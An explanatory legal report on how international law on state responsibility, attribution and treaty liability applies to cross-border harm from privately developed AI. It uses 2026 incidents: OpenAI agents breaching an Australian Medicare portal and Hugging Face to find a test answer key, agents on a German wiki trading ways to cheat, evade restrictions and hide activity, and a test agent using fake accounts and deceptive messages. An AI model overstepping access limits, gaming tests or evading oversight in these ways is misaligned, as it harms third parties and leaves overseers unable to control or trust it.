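# State responsibility and treaty liability for cross-border harm caused by privately developed technology

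## How a state can be made to answer for a private company's accident

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken a duty towards another state, and what it then owes. Its classic cases concern acts of government, such as an army crossing a border, a court denying a foreigner justice or a ministry seizing a foreigner's property. But much dangerous technology belongs to private companies. A chemical plant, a satellite or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do damage in a country whose government has no authority over the company that runs it.

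The International Law Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that writes down international law and proposes how it should develop. Its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) define the origin state, the country the harm comes from, as the state that has the activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The injured state is the one that suffers the harm, or whose people do. The two need not share a border, which matters much more for satellites and software than for factory smoke.

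### What binds states, and which court can hear them

States are legal equals, so one state's domestic law cannot determine what another state owes it, and there is no world parliament to make law for them all. The rules between states come mainly from treaties and customary international law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. An injured state therefore has to point to a treaty that both states have joined or to a customary rule.

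Finding a court is a separate problem. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The Court's publication *The Court at a glance* lists three ways to accept it. Two states can sign a special agreement to bring a particular dispute. A state can join one of the more than 300 treaties with a clause that sends later disputes about the treaty to the Court. Or it can make a standing declaration that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has done the same, though it may attach reservations that exclude whole categories of dispute.

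The United States accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew in 1985, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). Another government could therefore sue the United States there over an American company's technology only if a treaty clause gave the Court jurisdiction over the dispute or the United States agreed after the event. The UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, as it did on climate change, but these opinions are not binding.

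A state's responsibility arises "immediately as between the two States" when it wrongs another, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1938 in a ruling cited in the International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on state responsibility. A state can therefore owe compensation that no court has the power to order. The injured state then has to rely on negotiation, on arbitration if the other side agrees, or on countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to pressure the wrongdoer into complying.

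### One accident, followed through three channels

Suppose a company in the origin state tests an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. The agent escapes the test environment, enters the network of a private hospital in the injured state and corrupts its patient records. The hospital closes for two weeks and loses $30 million. No official in the origin state knew about the test.

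The injured state's government might first accuse the origin state of breaching international law. A claim of state responsibility requires conduct that international law treats as the state's own (attribution) and an obligation that the conduct breached. Because the intrusion was the company's doing, the origin state would normally answer only for what its own authorities did or failed to do, such as ignoring a warning or failing to require the company to assess the risk. The most relevant obligation is likely to be the no-harm rule, under which customary law requires a state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to other states from its territory. Due diligence means the care that can reasonably be expected of a state, so harm alone does not prove a breach. Whether the rule covers damage done purely through software is disputed. Even if it does, the claim fails if the origin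 state took reasonable care, however large the hospital's loss.

Under a treaty on international liability, the origin state would have to pay even if it had done everything right. The injured state would have to prove the damage and its cause, but not that the origin state had failed to supervise the company. No treaty of this kind exists for AI. If the same company's satellite had crashed through the hospital roof, the Space Liability Convention of 1972 could have applied, and the launching state would have owed compensation however carefully it had supervised the launch. Almost no other treaty imposes such liability on states. The International Law Commission found in its commentary to the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) that states accept it "essentially in the case of outer space activities".

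The hospital can also sue the company directly, without involving either government. This is a civil liability claim under domestic law, such as the law of negligence, so the hospital doesn't need to show that a state broke international law. It must find a court with jurisdiction over the company, establish which country's law applies, and collect the money, perhaps in a different country from the one where it won the judgment. For some industries, such as oil shipping and nuclear power, states have made treaties that settle much of this in advance, usually by making the operator pay without proof of fault, up to a limit. How such a scheme should work for AI is still undecided. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a 2026 paper on cross-border AI liability, treats as unsettled both whether liability without fault suits risks that developers may be unable to foresee or prevent, and which party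 in the chain should bear that liability.

These channels can be used at the same time. The hospital could sue the company while its government pressed a claim that regulators had ignored a warning. The International Law Commission stated explicitly that placing primary liability on the operator does not release the state from its own duty of prevention. The amount of compensation can also differ between channels. A state that has committed a wrong must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences. Treaties that require payment without a wrong tend to provide for "prompt and adequate" compensation, which may be less than the full loss. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability*, a book chapter on environmental damage, attributes this lower standard to the absence of a wrong, since the payment divides a loss among parties who may all be blameless.

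### Rules of conduct and rules of consequence

International lawyers separate primary rules, which determine what states must do, from secondary rules, which determine what follows when a state breaks one. The no-harm rule is primary. Secondary rules include those on attribution, on who may bring a claim, and on the duty of a state in breach to stop and make reparation.

The Commission's main text on the subject, the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, contains only secondary rules, which determine when a state has breached a duty and what follows from the breach. The Articles do not set duties for particular activities, such as running smelters, launching satellites or developing software, so an injured state must first establish the duty from another source. Much of the legal argument over AI accidents is therefore about primary rules, which impose the duties themselves. If states have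 no duty to supervise AI companies, the Articles cannot make a state responsible for failing to supervise them.

International liability, meaning a duty to pay for the effects of a lawful activity, is itself a primary rule, as the International Law Commission points out, because it is triggered by damage rather than by a breach. Suppose the satellite has hit the hospital and the launching state owes 30 million dollars. The state has done nothing wrong so far, but if it refuses to pay, the refusal is a breach, and the ordinary law of state responsibility then applies.

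Legal texts do not use "responsibility" and "liability" consistently. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses "liability" for what a state owes after failing to carry out its duties, which the International Law Commission calls "responsibility". Many domestic legal systems use the two words almost interchangeably. It is therefore safer to look at what triggers payment under a treaty than at which word the treaty uses.

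### How the Commission split the subject

The Commission began work on state responsibility in 1955. Its first special rapporteur (the member who drafts the texts on a topic), F. V. García Amador, wrote six reports on the substantive rules about injuries to foreigners and their property. Roberto Ago, who took over in 1963, stopped trying to codify the duties themselves and confined the project to secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for breaching a duty and what follows from the breach. This made the project manageable, but it left out harm caused without a wrongful act, such as when a lawful and carefully run nuclear plant ruins land in the next country.

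Ago recognised this in 1970, when he wrote that responsibility for the risks of lawful activities (he had space and nuclear activities in mind) rested on an "entirely different basis" and deserved separate study. In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Pemmaraju (2023) recounts what followed, partly from experience as the topic's last special rapporteur. In 1978 the Commission opened a second project, on harmful consequences of "acts not prohibited by international law", under Robert Quentin-Baxter.

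That project stalled for years over who should pay. Julio Barboza, who succeeded Quentin-Baxter in 1985, at first relied on strict liability of the state. Opponents asked why a state should be liable for lawful activities. By the mid-1990s Barboza favoured making the state responsible for failures of due diligence and the operator liable for the damage, regardless of fault. Meanwhile, the Commission had decided in 1992 to treat prevention separately from compensation, and in 1997 it formally divided the topic and gave prevention priority. A few governments, including those of Japan and the United Kingdom, would have preferred to drop compensation altogether.

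This work produced three texts. The Articles on State Responsibility date from 2001, as do the Prevention Articles, which set out what states should do about hazardous activities before an accident. The principles on allocating loss, which deal with compensation after an accident, followed in 2006.

None of the three is a treaty. Bodansky and Crook's *Introduction and Overview* records that the UN General Assembly commended the Articles on State Responsibility to governments and left open whether to adopt them. It commended the other two texts in 2006 and 2007. The 2006 principles are non-binding by design, and the Commission did not try to say in them which parts were already custom. The three texts therefore do not bind states by their own force, and a claimant who relies on one has to show that the provision reflects customary law.

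The split also affected who pays. An earlier draft by the International Law Commission had given particular importance to ensuring that the victim does not bear the entire loss. The 2006 text keeps that aim but places the loss primarily on the operator, backed by insurance and possibly by industry or state funds. The Commission dropped Barboza's first idea, a general rule that the origin state pays for accidents it could not have prevented, so an injured state that wants payment from another state without proving a breach still needs a specific treaty.

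### How a private loss becomes a government's claim

The hospital cannot bring a case before the International Court of Justice, but its government can if the Court has jurisdiction. The government can also take the matter up through diplomatic channels. In either case it is exercising diplomatic protection, which means invoking another state's responsibility for a wrongful act that injured one of its own nationals. Because diplomatic protection requires a wrongful act, it falls under state responsibility and does not help where the origin state took proper care.

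The old theory, which the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel stated in 1758, was that whoever harms a citizen harms the state. In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state that takes up a national's case is asserting its own right. The International Law Commission (2006), in its commentary on the practice, calls this a fiction and an exaggeration, but says the law still needs it because individuals have few international remedies of their own.

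Because of this fiction, the hospital's government alone decides under international law whether to claim, and it may stay silent for reasons unrelated to the case, such as a trade negotiation. If it does claim, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that it consult the hospital and pass on any compensation.

The victim must also be a national of the claiming state. The Commission's rules, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006), normally give a company the nationality of the state under whose law it was incorporated, and require it to have held that nationality continuously from the injury to the claim. If the hospital belonged to a company incorporated in a third country, the injured state would normally have no right to claim for that company's losses, even though the hospital was on its territory. The shareholders'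 home state usually could not claim for them either.

Under the rule on local remedies, an injured person's government normally cannot bring an international claim until that person has tried the courts of the state allegedly responsible, here the origin state. This makes sense for a trader who accepted the local courts by choosing to do business abroad, but less for a hospital that never dealt with the origin state and found the damage on its own servers. The 2006 articles therefore drop the requirement where the victim had no "relevant connection" with that state. The International Law Commission mentions fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident and a fallen space object as the sort of case that prompted the exception, but concedes that neither court decisions nor state practice give clear guidance on it. It is harder to say whether the exception would cover a hospital that rented computing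 services from a firm in the origin state.

A government avoids most of this when the state itself is injured directly. If the agent had corrupted the records of the injured state's tax authority, the state would not have to go through the origin state's courts before bringing a claim. A real accident could easily injure both the state and its nationals, and whether local remedies must be exhausted would then depend on which injury the claim mainly rests on.

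### Why private technology is the hard case

International law does not treat everything a country's citizens and companies do as the act of that country, though in principle it could. The International Law Commission's reasons are that a state should answer only for conduct that involves it as an organisation, and that the law should recognise when people act on their own account. A state can still be responsible for its own failures. For example, when private individuals seize an embassy, the host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it.

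The Articles on State Responsibility cover only states, and the International Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over corporations. The company that built the system therefore owes nothing directly to the injured state under the general law of state responsibility, even though it probably understood the risks best. The government that does owe a duty may have known very little about them. A treaty can require states to make companies pay, but the lawsuit then usually takes place in a domestic court.

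How much a government must know before it can be at fault was already contentious in the Commission's debates. In 1989 Barboza proposed that the origin state should have obligations only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. He later proposed that the state be presumed to know unless there was evidence to the contrary. Pemmaraju relates that many developing countries were still not satisfied, with the gas disaster at Bhopal in mind. It happened at a chemical plant in India controlled by Union Carbide, a company headquartered in the United States. A government in India's position might have no real control over the plant and no means of finding out how dangerous it was. Even a rich and well-staffed government may be in much the same position when a company tests an AI agent internally, unless its law obliges the company to inform it.

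## The AI incidents of 2026 that crossed borders

By late 2026 there were real cases to set beside the invented hospital example. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Its American rivals Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents, as has a British government institute. In the best-documented case, the injured party was a foreign government.

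### The Medicare statistics portal

In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces most of the company's later statement, which says that the model had difficulty obtaining the figures and then took actions OpenAI had not authorised. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), it entered the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the federal agency Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system.

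Once inside, the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

The company's agents had also obtained material from three other public bodies. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model obtained application settings, logs and website metadata. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey results, and OpenAI could not tell how much of this the department had meant to leave publicly accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, agents tried and failed to get past the access controls, and the material they obtained was apparently public. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) later reported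 that outside researchers had found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites. By 10 October, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

OpenAI discovered the Medicare entry only because it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the entry. The company did not tell anyone in Australia for another 30 days. The Hungarian news site Qubit's *Napi abszurd* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, during that period, on 1 September, and did not mention the entry.

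OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the entry, in a five-paragraph email to a public mailbox for security tips. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the agency alerted Australia's cyber security authorities the same day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

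OpenAI also told Services Australia in the email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Less than three weeks later, however, OpenAI publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This discrepancy matters because most of the public information about the agent's conduct comes from OpenAI's own records, and the Australian government has not published its full findings.

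### From a protest to a planned law

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. Albanese said he had spoken to Altman to express "Australia's extreme concern". He called the situation unacceptable, objected to the delay and the use of a general mailbox, and ordered an urgent review. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the government wanted advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

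In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its handling of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company offered dedicated support for the affected agencies, money from its US$1 billion global fund for the cyber defences of government and industry, and an Australian task force to draw lessons from the incidents. OpenAI had also cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned and paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. The offer looks a little like an ex gratia payment, which compensates a victim without admitting a legal duty to pay, but it came from a company and the money was not tied to any assessed loss. Albanese responded that the company had been very constructive and open since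 the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology in person to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and that it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any within days. Kwon also said he did not believe staff had used AI to write the September email, but Qubit, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the legal and security teams had used it for parts of the text,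 though people checked and sent the final version.

Both companies told the committee that they would welcome a reporting law. They acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. So no Australian rule had clearly obliged OpenAI to send even the email to the mailbox.

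On 10 November the government announced that it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Under the plan described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a new AI safety regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory security and safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly of cyber incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government will also consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Ministers plan to introduce a bill in 2027. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of press reports,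 states that companies that report incidents in time can expect some protection from penalties, but that the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

Several recommendations concern the government's own failings. Agencies would get clearer rules on when to escalate an incident, and they would shut down or separate systems that do not need an internet connection.

OpenAI has faced no legal consequences in Australia for the June breach. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. Albanese called the direct implications minor but said the incident was serious. He did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, but no investigation or court has tested this. Several Australian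 AI experts had called for a prosecution.

### The German programmers' wiki

The Australian case began with a notice from the company, but outsiders made the German one public. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents when they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI's agents had used the site as a message board from May onwards, trading ways to cheat on tasks, get round the company's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

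The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed the description. Nobody has reported stolen data or a financial loss, so the known harm is the defaced wiki and the cleanup.

The researchers' evidence for a link to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the agents signed with names that suggested a tie to the company, much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly afterwards. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, and the company then sent the European Commission a report on the incident. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this on 7 September without saying when the report had arrived. He added, according to CNA,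 that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. The affair prompted OpenAI to admit that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). Neither Reuters report mentions any step by the German government or says whether OpenAI ever warned the people who run the wiki.

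China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, commented on the wiki in an article on WeChat. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the ministry was most worried that agents that find a meeting place online can teach one another to evade detection, whereas a single agent that oversteps its limits may still be controllable. The ministry also criticised late disclosure. The companies involved had reportedly noticed the abnormal activity within weeks but issued no specific warning, and similar activity then reappeared on another platform outside China. The ministry advised stopping such an agent at once and preserving the records. In this account, it treated the episode as a safety failure by companies and did not accuse any government or suggest that the United States owed anyone anything.

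### Hugging Face and the first suspicion

The July breach that set off these reviews was on its face a domestic American matter, since Hugging Face is also a US company. It belongs in this section because of what the victim first believed.

In early August, the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the summer's disclosures and reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about four and a half days in Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answer key to a test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The OECD incident database entry *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* says the agents also broke into a customer's account at Modal Labs, but not into Modal's core platform. OpenAI still ranks the Hugging Face breach as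 the most severe its review has found.

Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had taken the intrusion for a deliberate attack by another frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that build the most advanced models. David Wroe and Justin Bassi of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Open Forum's *Running amok*, describe the suspected laboratory as "presumably Chinese". That may be their own inference. In the remark they quote, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, mentions only a frontier lab, which he suspected because the agent was so sophisticated. For at least five days, a victim with real technical skill knew that someone capable had broken in but could not tell whether it was an accident or an attack. OpenAI's own statement settled the question, and relying on such a statement would be uncomfortable if the company were in a rival state.

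### Anthropic's review and the British test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July it announced that its models had reached the production systems of three organisations, the first of them in April. None of the three had noticed before Anthropic notified them on 27 July, about three months after the first incident. One model had also published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. Anthropic said a configuration error, compounded by a misunderstanding with its testing partner Irregular, had left a test environment connected to the internet. Lowenstein Sandler does not say which countries the three organisations are in, so it is unclear whether this incident crossed a border.

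The British incident differs because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran the test. The analysis of whose conduct it was under international law therefore starts from a different point than it would for a company. To measure how capable agents were at their most dangerous, the institute deliberately gave them internet access and had the model providers' cyber safeguards switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, an agent targeted a real open-source project on GitHub, a US platform where programmers share code. It researched one of the project's maintainers, created fake accounts to simulate support for its proposals, and messaged real people to try to get them or their AI assistants to run malicious code. It also briefly reached a third party's isolated test container.

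AISI's own security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, and the institute contained it within about an hour. It told GitHub before publishing a preliminary report on 4 August. GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with the institute to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the affected users. Their nationalities are not public. It is also unclear when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

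Lowenstein Sandler warns against lumping the three summer disclosures together, because OpenAI reported a containment failure, Anthropic a configuration error, and AISI a connection it had opened deliberately. Those differences will matter to any claim about how much care a company or government took. However, the firm wrote on 5 August, while the investigations were still running, and relied on each organisation's own account.

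### Claims against Washington or London

As of early December 2026, the press had reported no claim by any government against the United States or the United Kingdom over these incidents. Albanese protested to the head of a company. Australia's planned measures target AI developers and its own agencies, and none of the announced recommendations would require anything of the US government. A confidential approach to Washington remains possible because the full review is unpublished. Albanese cited national security as the reason.

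The US government has made no reported comment on the Medicare breach. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Премєр Австралії заявив про втручання штучного інтелекту в урядовий веб-сайт* (2026) comes closest to reporting one. It names President Donald Trump, who also spoke at the United Nations that week, as an opponent of the limits on AI that others were demanding after the incidents. Australia, by contrast, had joined 21 other countries on 21 September in calling for global oversight of AI development. In October its assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton, criticised the American reliance on self-regulation, saying that the market rewards speed and capability and will not solve the problem alone. He did not allege that the United States had broken a legal duty.

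Australia's failure to claim is weak evidence about what the law requires. The portal belonged to a government agency, so the rule on local remedies would not have barred a claim. But Australia had little damage to show, and it had other interests at stake. The government wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it expects this to bring more "access and influence", and OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had also apologised and offered help within a week of the disclosure. A government in that position can easily prefer a new domestic law to a legal dispute with an ally, whatever it thinks of the merits.

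| Incident | What the agents reached | Known harm | Who found it | Delay before notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government sites, June | Medicare statistics portal: internal files, credentials, aggregate data. Less at other agencies | No patient records found taken; no published figure for loss | OpenAI, in August | 84 days | Apology and offers of support; protest to OpenAI, review, bill due in 2027 |
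| German wiki, from May | Publicly editable site for programmers | More than 15,000 edits; disputed tampering | Outside researchers, after OpenAI had learned of it privately | Not public; European Commission had a report by 7 September | Commission asked for precision; Chinese ministry issued a warning |
| Hugging Face, July | Production systems; a Modal Labs customer's account | Intrusion of about four and a half days | Hugging Face | OpenAI came forward 5 days after the victim's disclosure | Report to law enforcement; wider review by OpenAI |
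| Anthropic tests, from April | Production systems of three organisations | Intrusions; malicious package on PyPI | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Notice to all three; public disclosure |
| UK AISI test, July | GitHub project and its users; a test container | Fake accounts and deceptive messages | AISI, within four days | GitHub told before 4 August | Containment, clean-up with GitHub, public report |

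## When a private company's conduct counts as the state's own

Australia protested to OpenAI about the break-in to the Medicare portal. A claim against the United States would have to show either that the break-in counts in law as American conduct or that American officials breached a duty of their own. Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility contain the rules on attribution, and under them a company's conduct seldom counts as the state's own.

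### Attribution and breach

Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 requires the two elements seen in the hospital example, attribution and breach, and the conduct may be an action or an omission. The United Nations edition of the Articles, which includes the International Law Commission's commentary and extracts from court decisions, explains that there is no general third element. Damage is required only if the particular obligation requires it. For example, a state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches the treaty by not enacting it, even if nobody suffers a loss.

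Article 3 adds that international law alone determines whether the act is wrongful. The United States therefore could not use an American statute permitting risky AI tests as a defence. An international claim would also depend little on whether the agent in the Medicare case broke Australian criminal law.

By default, private conduct does not count as the state's own. In 1923, killers on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. A group of jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible in such a case only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and bring the criminal to justice. Greece could therefore be responsible for failing to take those measures, but not for the murders themselves.

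A company's conduct does not become a government's own merely because the government helped to cause it, for example by subsidising the company or licensing its data centres. The grounds for attribution are a closed list unless a special rule adds to them, as space law does for private space activities.

### Officials and bodies with public powers

Article 4 covers state organs, including ministries, courts, legislatures, armed forces, police and local councils. A government cannot avoid responsibility for an agency's conduct by giving the agency its own legal personality and budget. *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, a paper by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), applies these rules to computer operations. In its example, a state's defence department disables the systems of another country's tax office.

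Under Article 5, a private company's conduct counts as the state's own only when domestic law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is using that authority at the time. The Commission calls this "a narrow category". A security firm running a prison qualifies when it detains inmates. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. State ownership is not decisive, and it is not enough that the law permits or regulates an activity.

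Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ or empowered body acting in an official capacity counts as the state's even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The UN Human Rights Committee held Sri Lanka responsible for an army officer's abduction of a man and considered it irrelevant that the officer's superiors had known nothing about it. By contrast, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found that an agent of the state-controlled airline Iran Air was acting privately when demanding extra money for a seat that a passenger had already booked.

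The remaining provisions in this group have little bearing on technology companies. Article 6 covers officials lent to another state, Article 9 covers people who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed, and Article 10 covers rebels who become the government.

### Instructions, direction or control

Article 8 covers people and companies with no official status. Their conduct counts as the state's own if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, at the time. Any one of the three is enough. Most of the litigation has been about how much control is required.

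In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting the government of Nicaragua, and helped them select targets. Nicaragua argued that everything the contras did was therefore American conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses in general. A force's heavy dependence on a state, or even the state's general control over it, was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

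The UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in 1999, in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on the ties between the Bosnian Serb forces and the government in Belgrade. The judges asked whether Belgrade had "overall control", meaning that it not only paid and equipped the forces but also helped plan and supervise their military operations. Belgrade did not need to have ordered each act. The judges reasoned that an organised group carries out a series of operations, and that a state could otherwise avoid responsibility by pointing to the absence of specific instructions.

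The International Court of Justice chose between the two tests in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. It kept the effective control test and required proof of such control for each operation. It noted that the criminal tribunal tries individuals and had not needed to rule on state responsibility. The Court said overall control might be a suitable test of whether a war is international, but that this is a separate matter from whether a state committed a specific act. It rejected overall control as a test of responsibility because it stretched the link between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". Bosnia also argued that genocide consists of so many acts that the Court should look at control over the whole campaign. The Court refused, because the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful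 act unless a special rule clearly says so.

The Court still found that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent the genocide, which killed more than 7,000 people (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, 2007). A claimant who cannot attribute the conduct to a state can therefore still win by showing that the state failed to act when it had a duty to do so.

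State ownership of a company does not by itself establish state control. The Iran–United States tribunal did not treat a state-owned Iranian oil company's seizure of an American firm's property as Iran's act, because it found no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. It did treat a company's conduct as the state's where the government had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result.

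### Conduct a state adopts afterwards

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's if the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' original attack as an act of Iran, though it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. After the attack, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue until the United States gave in to pressure, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The Court held that from then on, the occupation and the detention of the hostages were acts of the Iranian state.

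A state does not adopt private conduct merely by approving of it, because the Commission requires adoption to be clear and unequivocal. Benefiting from the conduct may not be enough either. When unknown men seized a suspect in Yugoslavia and delivered him to the NATO-led force in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal used Article 11 as guidance and concluded that the force was a "mere beneficiary" of the kidnapping. By analogy, an intelligence service that received files from a company's runaway agent would probably not adopt the theft just by reading them. If the service told the company to keep the agent inside the foreign network, the case would look much more like Tehran.

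The Commission also recognizes that a state may accept responsibility for conduct it tried to prevent and deeply regrets. The United States could do this for an American company's accident to calm a dispute. If it only expressed regret, the conduct would remain private.

### Four AI cases

The Medicare break-in is the simplest case because a commercial laboratory acted alone. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and training an experimental model is not an exercise of governmental authority. Nobody has reported that American officials ordered or controlled the task, and the US government has not adopted the break-in as its own. The break-in was therefore not an act of the United States. The agent's autonomy does not affect this conclusion, which would be the same if an OpenAI employee had broken into the portal by hand.

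Autonomy matters more in domestic law. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil on the Hugging Face break-in. He points out that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had done the same thing, but that American law treats an AI agent very differently for now. That uncertainty affects a lawsuit against the company but does not make the company's government any more or less responsible.

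When a laboratory works under government contract, whether its conduct is attributed to the state depends on what the contract told it to do. Suppose a defence ministry pays a laboratory to look for weaknesses in the ministry's own networks, and the laboratory's agent strays into a foreign hospital's network. Under the Nicaragua judgment, payment and dependence are not enough for attribution. Nor are the ministry's lawful instructions, because according to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives such instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. The test is whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and entering the hospital's network clearly went beyond it. Suppose instead that the ministry had ordered the laboratory to enter that network and copy files, and the agent also corrupted the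 patient records. The damage would then look incidental to a mission that was the state's own.

The state's position would be worse if officials effectively controlled the operation as it ran, because the conduct would then be the state's even if the agent or the laboratory ignored a particular order. It would also be worse if a statute had given the laboratory public powers, such as the power to carry out surveillance, because under Articles 5 and 7 the state would answer even for excesses in the use of those powers. A ministry that buys a model and has its own staff run it cannot rely on any of these distinctions, because the people operating it are state organs.

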